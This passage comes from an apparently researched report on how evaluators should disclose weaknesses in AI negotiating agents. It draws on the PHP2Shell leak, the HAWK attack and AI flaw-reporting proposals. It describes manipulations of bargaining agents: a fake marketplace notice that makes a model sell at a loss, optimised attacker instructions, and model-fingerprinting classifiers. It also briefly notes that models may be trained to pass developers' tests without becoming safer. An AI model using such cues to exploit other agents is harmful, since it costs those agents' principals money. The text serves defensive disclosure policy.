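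The plan was to get the fix to the largest web hosts before releasing it publicly on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake and deleted it only after people had copied it (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, but could not release immediately because the distributors who deliver PHP to many users were still packaging the fix.

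The leak caused alarm without giving people enough information to protect themselves. The most common advice was to switch off a setting that mattered for only one of the two flaws. The first temporary protection recommended for the other flaw was to remove a memory limit, a counterintuitive step that Daubois did not find in any of the public write-ups. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that some organisations, including the BBC and Wikimedia, temporarily restricted access to their sites.

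Attackers had started before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*). Many more attempts followed soon after the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 27 October, researchers and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that some attacks had succeeded (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*).

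The feared mass hacking did not happen in the first days. Whittaker (2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*) attributes this both to the coordination, which largely held, and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which stemmed from an incomplete part of the original fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

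The case shows the value of an outside deadline, since a known problem had gone unresolved for two years without one. It also shows the risk of a short deadline. The developers needed 71 days from Calif's report to the release, and a strict 30-day deadline would have made the details public on 10 September, 15 days before there was a draft fix to review.

### HAWK: publishing before anyone depends on the design

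HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Signature schemes are mathematical methods for proving who sent a message. On 28 July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). They found the attack with the Claude Mythos Preview model, which worked for 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

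The attack roughly halved HAWK's key strength in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers helped to verify the attack before it was published and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

The weakness in HAWK resembles a strategic tendency because it was in the design itself, and no small patch would have removed it. But nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the weakness put no one at risk and saved future users from adopting a weak scheme. Publishing a profile of a model that already negotiates for thousands of firms could put those firms at risk. The closest equivalent to the HAWK case would be testing a model's bargaining before its release, when the developer can still change it and nobody's money depends on it.

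### Disclosure rules for AI models

Several researchers have tried to extend the software rules to behaviour that is merely undesirable, which the rules were not written to cover. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose that developers publish an extended model card describing what a model is for and how it performs. People could then report cases where the model falls short of that description. An independent panel would settle disputes, and the range of problems covered could grow as people find new uses for the model.

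Under this proposal, a bargaining tendency would count as a flaw if it contradicted something the developer had said. Accepting loss-making contracts would clearly be a flaw if the developer had described the model in its card as suitable for procurement. Conceding in the fourth round of a negotiation probably would not be one if the card didn't cover negotiation.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a similar approach. In August 2024, 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's safety programme paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. The remedy was therefore a better description of the model, which a developer could also provide for a tendency it cannot remove.

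*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, with rules of conduct for the researchers who submit them. It calls on developers to accept reports about more than security and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Because the same flaw often affects several companies' models, it also proposes a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone who needs it. Such a centre would suit weaknesses that many models share, such as the bias toward the first proposal.

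Some researchers still lack legal protection. Disclose.io (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none protects security researchers who use AI in their work.

Developers' reporting programmes have mostly covered security flaws and serious misuse. OpenAI's bug bounty, which opened in 2023, excluded the content of a model's answers unless it had a direct security effect. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, directed reports of jailbreaks and objectionable content to the feedback tools in its products. Under those rules, a report that a model gives in too early would probably have been treated as ordinary product feedback. An evaluator who wants to warn developers early may therefore need to find the right team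 at each company without help from these programmes.

### Where a tendency differs from a software flaw

A software patch can remove a flaw without changing much else, but a tendency to concede is spread across a model's weights, so training it away may change how the model behaves in other situations. Adding instructions can also have side effects. In Liu's tests, the loyalty instructions made deals much rarer.

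In Rescorla's comparison, D is the damage done before users install the fix. Without a fix, D keeps growing until deployers add their own protections or change models. Unless S, the damage from secret exploitation, grows as well, the threshold D/(S + D) approaches 1, so publication is justified only if attackers would almost certainly have found the tendency anyway.

Fixes are also harder to verify in models than in software. A PHP server either runs the attacker's code or it doesn't, but a model that accepted bad deals in 30% of negotiations might now accept them in 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 290 negotiations with each version. The result would apply only to the game and instructions tested.

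Software disclosure rules do allow for problems without a quick fix. CERT/CC extends its deadline when a solution requires changing a standard, and Anthropic agrees a separate timetable with the vendor when a specification has to change. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has a section called "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix". For an agent, a deployer could do this by adding separate software that enforces a price limit, without waiting for a new model.

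A developer may also regard the tendency as correct behaviour. Anthropic, for example, would presumably not make Claude less considerate toward the other party just because some sellers take advantage of it. In software, a vendor's refusal to fix a flaw can be a reason to publish sooner, and VulnCheck warns that its coordinated timeline may no longer apply if a vendor says it won't fix one. Applying that rule to a deliberate trait would expose the model's users to exploitation and would be unlikely to change the developer's mind.

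The same trait in a model can help one user and hurt another. Someone who has to sell a bike before moving tomorrow may want an agent that concedes quickly, while a dealer with a full shop would rather wait. Software flaws rarely divide legitimate users like this, since almost nobody wants strangers to run code on their server. Any money a seller's agent concedes also goes to the buyer, who may be using the same model. Making the model firmer for everyone could cause more deals to fail without improving the average user's result.

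Deployers have to take much of the useful action themselves. PHP updates also have to be installed by many separate organisations, but they all install the same fix. A deployer protecting its agent has to choose a price limit for its own market, test it and decide when a human should step in. Unlike the PHP team, the developer of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once. The developer cannot do this for an open model such as GPT-OSS-120B, which people run on their own computers.

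Warning thousands of deployers in advance would also make a leak likely. If 1,000 firms receive a warning and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Some of those firms would also have a reason to use the warning themselves. Walmart deals with agents as both a buyer and a seller, so early notice of a weakness in a popular model would help it protect its own agents but could also help it get better terms from other people's. When CERT/CC warns a company about a server flaw, the company has no lawful way to profit by attacking its customers. But waiting for a buyer's agent to raise its offer is lawful bargaining, so the threat of prosecution would not deter firms from trying it.

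Finally, exploitation of the tendency may leave no sign. CERT/CC, Anthropic and VulnCheck can all speed up publication when attacks begin, and they can often detect attacks from crashed programs or traffic to decoy servers. A bad price is hard to tell from an ordinary one, and the participants in Project Deal barely noticed which model had got them worse terms. A marketplace could set up its own decoys, such as buyers running popular models, and check whether sellers treat them differently. Otherwise, an evaluator would have to set a deadline without knowing how much harm was already taking place.

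### What carries over

Advance notice to the developer is still useful, even if it can't lead to a patch. The developer can check the evaluator's method, as HAWK's designers did with Anthropic's attack, and point out if the test used an outdated version or unusual instructions. It can also prepare advice for deployers, so that a weakness is published with a workable protection. Without that advice, people who know only that something is wrong pass on the first remedy they hear, as happened with the PHP leak.

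Deadlines also carry over, provided they are long enough for the recipient to do something about the problem. A developer could write guidance on price limits within 45 days, but it may need months to train and test a new model. A deadline tied to the release of the next model would let the developer decide when the public learns about the problem, which is what fixed deadlines are meant to prevent.

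Evaluators can also have the same conflicts of interest as security researchers. Ian McKellar, in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), pointed out that Google benefits when it publishes flaws in competitors' products. He added that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, and that treating those flaws the same way was critical to Project Zero's credibility. An AI company that publishes profiles of rivals' models has the same conflict, and should give its competitors the notice and deadlines it applies to itself.

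The security field's distrust of secrecy applies fairly well to a model's tendencies. A large counterparty would do its own research anyway, so r is probably close to 1 for it, and withholding the profile mainly hinders smaller sellers.

Cryptographers design for this situation by following a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A purchasing agent's equivalent of the key is the principal's reservation value. The deployer should keep that value private and assume that the seller knows which model it uses and how it tends to bargain. Bargaining can't fully meet Kerckhoffs's standard, because the seller can always refuse to trade. But a deployer can test how much its agent loses to a seller who has read the profile, and lower the price cap or change models if the loss is too large.

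## What evaluators should publish, delay, restrict or withhold

A study of how models bargain produces a leaderboard, averages, complete conversations and sometimes a set of attacks that work. Evaluators can release some of these outputs and hold back others, because a company choosing a purchasing agent may need only the scores, while an attacker would most want the attacks.

Evaluators have four main options. They can publish the output openly, so that anyone can read it at once. They can delay it for everyone until a date or event they name in advance. They can share it on request with people who identify themselves and explain why they need it. Or they can withhold it from everyone except themselves and those who can fix the problem.

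The table below is a proposal, not an established standard. Most of the rows depend on how hard it would be for an attacker to produce the same material, and whether buyers and researchers could manage with less detail.

| Output | What buyers and researchers gain | What an attacker gains | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Help in choosing a model | A hint about which models are soft | Open release |
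| Average tendency | An explanation of the ranking, and a guide to setting limits | A better opening plan | Open release, with the test conditions |
| Response to a particular cue | A warning about one weakness | A move to copy | Delay, with the exact wording on request |
| Transcripts | A way to check the scoring | Material for building a practice opponent | Open release of a random sample, the rest on request |
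| Optimised attacker instructions | A demanding test for defences | A working attack | Withhold, except from developers and vetted testers |
| Fingerprint database | A check on which model a provider serves | Some saved time and money | Open release if it is cheap to rebuild |
| Live positions | Proof that the results are real | Advance notice of orders | Delay until the position closes |

### Rankings and tendencies

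Buyers need public rankings because they can't rely on their own experience, as the users who failed to notice worse deals showed. A good ranking can tell buyers a lot without helping an attacker much. On the public *TERMS-Bench* site by Zhang and colleagues, one version of the test is scored in dollars and reports how often a model loses money, how often it walks away from a deal and how much available profit it fails to capture. In another version, each model starts with $100 and makes purchases over 50 periods, carrying its cash forward. A purchasing manager can use such results directly, while an attacker learns which models lose money but not how to cause the losses.

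The site also reports how often a model agrees to a deal when no price would benefit both sides. Zhang and colleagues list this measure separately from the others and give no overall score, so a high deal rate can't offset bad agreements.

Average tendencies are also usually safe enough to publish. A seller who reads that a model concedes in every round might become more patient, but could learn the same thing by waiting through one conversation. The deployer may never read the conversations, but can respond to the published result by setting a firmer limit. The evaluator should publish the model version, its role, its instructions and the date with the result, because a change in any of these can make the figures misleading. It should also report how much the tendency changes under other instructions. This helps deployers more than attackers, because only deployers can change the instructions.

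If someone who knows about a tendency could use it in a way that costs real users money, the evaluator should treat it as a response to a cue, even if it is as simple as Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection.

### Cues and working attacks

Many cues affect models only mildly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, losses were small when the opponent's messages hinted at its stance. An evaluator can publish that kind of result. Delaying publication makes sense when a particular message reliably makes a model accept terms worse than no deal.

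It is harder to decide whether to publish optimised attacker instructions, because defenders can use them too. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the defensive rules that models wrote after reading about their own losses also helped in the auction. With these rules, the attacker no longer made a profit of 25 or more on an item worth 30 in any game. If only the research team could see the attacks, other developers couldn't use them to build the same defence.

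An evaluator can publish defensive rules without publishing the attacks they guard against. A rule such as "Calculate your profit from the original payoff formula, whatever the other player says about it" partly reveals the attack but doesn't include the wording that worked. The evaluator can also publish the search method and the size of each model's loss, and give the messages that worked to the model's developer.

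Deployers will want to know whether the attacks work on their own agents. The evaluator could offer to run the attacks for them, but an agent's operator can normally read every message the agent receives, so anyone could collect the attacks by submitting an agent for testing. To prevent this, the evaluator could run an agent with the deployer's instructions on its own computers and return only the agent's losses and some advice. The deployer would have to trust the evaluator with private instructions, but could replace the real reservation values in them with invented ones.

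### Transcripts

Transcripts let other researchers find errors in a study, such as a statement wrongly counted as a lie or an offer the software misread. But a reader with thousands of transcripts can also work out when each model gives in and which phrases come just before a concession. An evaluator that publishes all its transcripts therefore discloses any finding that readers can extract from them, even if its report leaves that finding out.

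Zhang and colleagues chose the three negotiations on the *TERMS-Bench* site to show a model winning a good share of the surplus, declining when no worthwhile deal existed, and failing. These examples are enough to show a buyer what the test looks like, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show how often the scoring is wrong.

Evaluators can let outsiders check their scoring by publishing a random sample of transcripts instead of the full set. Suppose an outsider checks a sample of 50 and finds no scoring errors. If 6% of all the transcripts contained an error, the chance of finding none in 50 would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so the outsider can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 6%. Fifty transcripts spread across ten models would reveal little about any one model. Researchers who need more could request the full set and agree not to pass it on.

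### Live positions

A trading contest can publish its results after each position closes and still show readers that the organiser didn't alter the record during the delay. The standard method is to put each trade, together with a long random number, through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. The organiser publishes the code immediately, and the trade and the random number later. Readers can then put both through the same function and check that the code matches. Without the random number, an adversary could test likely trades until one produced the published code.

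The organiser also has to keep the positions from becoming public through other channels. In Alpha Arena, a delay on the organiser's website would have achieved little, because anyone with an account's wallet address could see its trades on the exchange's public ledger. The organiser would have needed to keep the addresses secret or use an exchange without such a ledger.

### What evaluators do now

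Researchers who study fingerprinting have mostly chosen to publish their code and data. Lugoloobi and colleagues released the code and labelled browsing traces from their experiment so that others could reproduce and extend the work. They acknowledge that attackers and website operators now have the same tool. Yan and colleagues put CAPTA's reference fingerprints and evaluation data in a public online demo, and promise to release the source code once a venue accepts the paper.

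Wang and colleagues published more than the proposed scheme would allow. Their paper names each target model and its losses, prints one attack from each game in the main text, and adds an example from each group of attacks in an appendix. It also describes each step of the search procedure. The main-text examples don't say which model they were used against, which makes them slightly harder to reuse.

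The UK government's institute for testing AI began with much more secrecy. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish only some of its results. In May 2024 it released test results for five chatbots under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Before its first Frontier AI Trends Report, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

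The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 models and states that it does not aim to compare specific models or developers. It leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. By 2026, the institute was also publishing evaluations of named models, including one of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. These evaluations are only a partial precedent for bargaining profiles because they mostly concern what people could do with a model rather than how a counterparty could exploit it.

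METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed that Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

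Evaluators can also tell readers when little is missing from a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, none of the four companies redacted anything that mattered to METR's conclusions. An evaluator that withholds attack messages could add a similar statement to a bargaining profile.

### The case for withholding

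The main reason to withhold a working attack is that publishing it would give it to people who could not have built it themselves, from the mid-sized attackers in the cost model to an individual selling one bike.

An evaluator that is unsure how much harm a finding could do can delay publication briefly to find out, because it cannot take the finding back once it is published.

Six months after a test, however, many buyers will be choosing between newer models and will have little use for the results, while attackers can still use them against deployers that haven't upgraded. A long delay can therefore remove most of the benefit of publication while leaving much of the harm, so results should be delayed only as long as someone is using the time to prepare a defence.

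Withholding also delays misuse less than it used to. Wang and colleagues published their search procedure, and a coding agent could probably set up a similar one for someone who can't program. Keeping the winning messages secret stops people from copying them, but anyone willing to search for a few days could still find their own.

### The case against withholding

A company that can't see how well models bargain may choose a weak one and never find out. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* illustrates this problem with jailbreaking tests. Its summary says that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, but it doesn't name them. Policymakers can learn from this that safeguards vary widely, but a company choosing between the two models can't tell which is harder to jailbreak.

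Restriction may also give developers a veto over what evaluators publish. Anthropic made redactions in the METR assessment to avoid helping rival developers, which is different from protecting users. A developer could make a similar argument against publishing a bad bargaining score, saying that attackers would use it to choose which model to target.

The danger is greatest when an evaluator relies on the developer for access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything publicly because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives METR's team access similar to an employee's. An evaluator of bargaining rarely needs such access because it can pay to use the released model like any other customer. It can ask the developer to check the results and suggest a delay, but make the final decision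 itself.

An evaluator can agree to redactions and still be critical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A further objection is that outsiders can't judge a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this argument about the risk of humans losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and training may have taught models to do well on developers' tests without making them safer. Bargaining tests are also new, and small changes to the instructions can alter the results. An unexplained label such as "suitable for procurement" would therefore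 deserve little trust.

Withholding information about only some models can mislead buyers or help attackers. If an evaluator leaves the most exploitable models out of its table, buyers will think the remaining results are typical. If it writes "details withheld" beside only those models, attackers will know which models to target. Evaluators should instead run the same search against every model, publish every model's losses and withhold the attack messages for all of them.

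Evaluators could settle part of this disagreement by measuring uplift before they publish. In a similar study in biology, the AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI models as for those who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

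An evaluator could run the same kind of comparison on a draft profile by hiring people to sell to agents, letting them all practise on the model, and showing the profile to half of them. If both groups got similar prices, publishing the profile would add little risk. If the prices differed greatly, the evaluator would have reason to remove some detail and repeat the test.

### Hiding model names

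Evaluators can publish results under code names such as "Red" so that attackers don't know which model to target. This protects users only if nobody can match the code name to the model, and a bargaining study gives an attacker several ways to do so.

One way to identify an anonymized model is to repeat the test. Suppose a table shows that "Model C" keeps only 20% of the surplus as a buyer, while the other eight models keep at least 45%. An attacker could play ten negotiations with each of the nine. If a model's share typically varies by 20 percentage points between negotiations, the average of ten will typically be off by 20/√10, or about 6 points, which is accurate enough to pick out Model C. At 20 cents each, the 90 negotiations would cost $18.

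This attacker learned from the anonymous table that a weak model existed and how to find it. But the attacker produced most of the finding alone, so publishing the name would have added very little. Honest buyers who don't want to run 90 negotiations lose the most from the code name.

Publishing transcripts would make matching even easier, because a few hundred negotiations would probably contain enough text for a classifier to recognise each model from its writing. If the evaluator lists the models it tested and hides only which result belongs to which model, an attacker can also compare the results with other leaderboards. Five models can be matched to five code names in 120 ways, but one confident match cuts that to 24, and a second cuts it to six.

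Code names are more useful when they are temporary. An evaluator could warn all deployers that one popular model accepts money-losing offers after a certain kind of fake notice, then name the model two weeks later. Attackers could identify the model sooner by testing each candidate, but some deployers would have added a price check by then.

Publishing ranges instead of exact figures is a better compromise. A buyer who reads that a model "keeps less than a third of the surplus" knows enough to avoid it. A seller loses some precision, but the exact figure probably wouldn't apply to a particular company's agent anyway.

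### Keeping tests private

An evaluator can name the models and keep the test secret. This is mainly to stop developers from training on the questions, which would raise the scores without improving the models. In its May 2024 tests, the AI Security Institute used more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. It also ran public and private hacking exercises. The models did about equally well on both, so they had probably not just memorised published solutions.

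Private tests like Gray Swan's also give attackers less information, but outsiders can't tell whether they are fair. One solution is to let a second evaluator inspect the tests and publish an opinion.

Bargaining tests can be partly public. *TERMS-Bench* generates each negotiation from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices in it. An evaluator could publish the rules and keep the seeds for the next round of testing secret, so nobody could prepare for the exact negotiations.

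A developer could still train a model to beat the published opponent, because that opponent is a program with fixed rules. To detect this, the evaluator could also test each model against a few undisclosed types of opponent. A model that does well against the public opponents but badly against the undisclosed ones has probably been trained to beat the public ones.

### Case 1: a table of surplus shares

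Suppose an evaluator has a table like Liang and Xu's, which gives the buyer's average share of the surplus in self-play for each provider's models. The evaluator has to decide whether to publish the table with the providers' names.

A reader could easily misunderstand these provider averages, as Qwen's high figure showed. The evaluator should therefore replace them with each model's results as a buyer and as a seller against other models. An attacker would also learn more from these results, such as which models sell at low prices.

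But a buyer can try a low opening offer without reading anything, and loses almost nothing if the seller refuses. The table helps a deployer more. If a company sells 1,000 items with a surplus of $40 each, and the table helps it choose a model that keeps 10 percentage points more of that surplus, the company gains $4,000.

That money comes from the company's customers, so the table mostly changes who gets the surplus. It does more good overall if it also shows which models fail to close worthwhile deals, because those failures leave both sides worse off.

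The evaluator should publish the table openly, with names, as soon as the developers have had a chance to correct factual errors. It should include the instructions and model versions, and give ranges where the figures depend heavily on the prompt.

### Case 2: a cue that makes one model accept losing offers

Suppose the evaluator finds that a fake marketplace notice makes Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, sell at a loss in 19 of 20 trials. The notice does not affect other models. The evaluator can say nothing, publish the exact message, or publish a warning that names the model and the type of notice but leaves out the wording.

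The best choice depends on how many people would use the attack and how quickly deployers would respond. Suppose agents running Heron conduct a million negotiations a month, 200,000 of them without software to check the price. Each successful attack costs $25, and the developer will retire Heron after a year. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Choice | Share of unprotected negotiations attacked successfully | Losses in the first month | Losses over a year |
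|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.1% | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Publish the exact message | 2% | $100,000 | About $200,000 |
| Publish a warning without the message | 0.3% | $15,000 | About $30,000 |

With silence, losses stay the same every month because nobody adds a defence. For the other two rows, the assumption is that half of the remaining unprotected negotiations gain a price check each month, so losses halve each month. The warning does the least damage because it leads people to add price checks at the same rate as the full message does, but attracts far fewer attackers.

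The result changes if deployers are slow to act on the warning. If only a tenth of the remaining unprotected negotiations gain a price check each month, the warning leads to losses of about $108,000 over the year, more than if evaluators had stayed silent. With these numbers, the warning is worthwhile only if at least about a quarter gain one each month.

The evaluator should therefore prepare the response before publishing. It should send Heron's developer the message and the transcripts, with a deadline. Meanwhile, it can publicly advise all deployers to check prices with separate software, which is sensible for every model and reveals nothing about Heron. A developer that hosts its own model knows its customers, so it can contact them directly on the day of the warning.

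When the deadline arrives, the evaluator should publish the model's name, the type of notice, the failure rate and the evidence that a price check works. It should give the exact wording only to the developer and to researchers who agree to keep it private. It can release the wording once Heron is out of service or a new test shows that the message no longer works. If attackers start using the message before then, the evaluator should publish enough of it for deployers to recognise and block it.

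### Case 3: a classifier that identifies agents

A research group that has built a classifier for identifying the model behind a visiting agent could release everything, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, or keep the data and code private.

Secrecy would achieve very little for a method like CAPTA. If Yan and colleagues had published the questions but not the fingerprints, an attacker could have rebuilt the fingerprints of all 25 models for about $110 to $420. The fingerprints also work across tasks. Those collected with a neutral request still identified seven models with about 99% accuracy when the agents asked for weather reports or flight information.

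The browser traces are more expensive to collect. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that training on less than a third of the data gave nearly the best accuracy, so an attacker might need to spend only around $1,000. These classifiers also work badly on websites they weren't trained on, so the released traces are of limited use to most shops, and the code saves those shops more work than the data does.

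Openness helps defenders. Customers can check whether a provider is serving the model they paid for. Agent developers can test whether a disguise hides which model their agent uses, even from a classifier trained on that disguise. Auditors can visit a shop with several models and check whether it shows them different prices. This is hard to do with only one model, because a shop that targets a particular model can show ordinary pages to all the others.

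The group should therefore release the method, the accuracy figures, the code and the reference data. It should tell the main agent developers a few weeks earlier, so they can decide whether their agents should refuse such questions or ask the user first.

The decision would be different if outsiders could not rebuild the data cheaply. For example, a large marketplace could train a classifier on millions of real visits, including visits by agents with private harnesses that no one else can run. Publishing the classifier would give other sellers an ability they could not otherwise get, and publishing the records of those visits could reveal what customers were shopping for. The marketplace should keep the data private and let outside researchers test the classifier under supervision.

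The group should also not connect its classifier to a list of weaknesses, because a program that recognises Heron and immediately sends it the fake notice would let an unskilled seller attack every Heron agent that visits. The group should withhold a program like that even if the classifier is already public.
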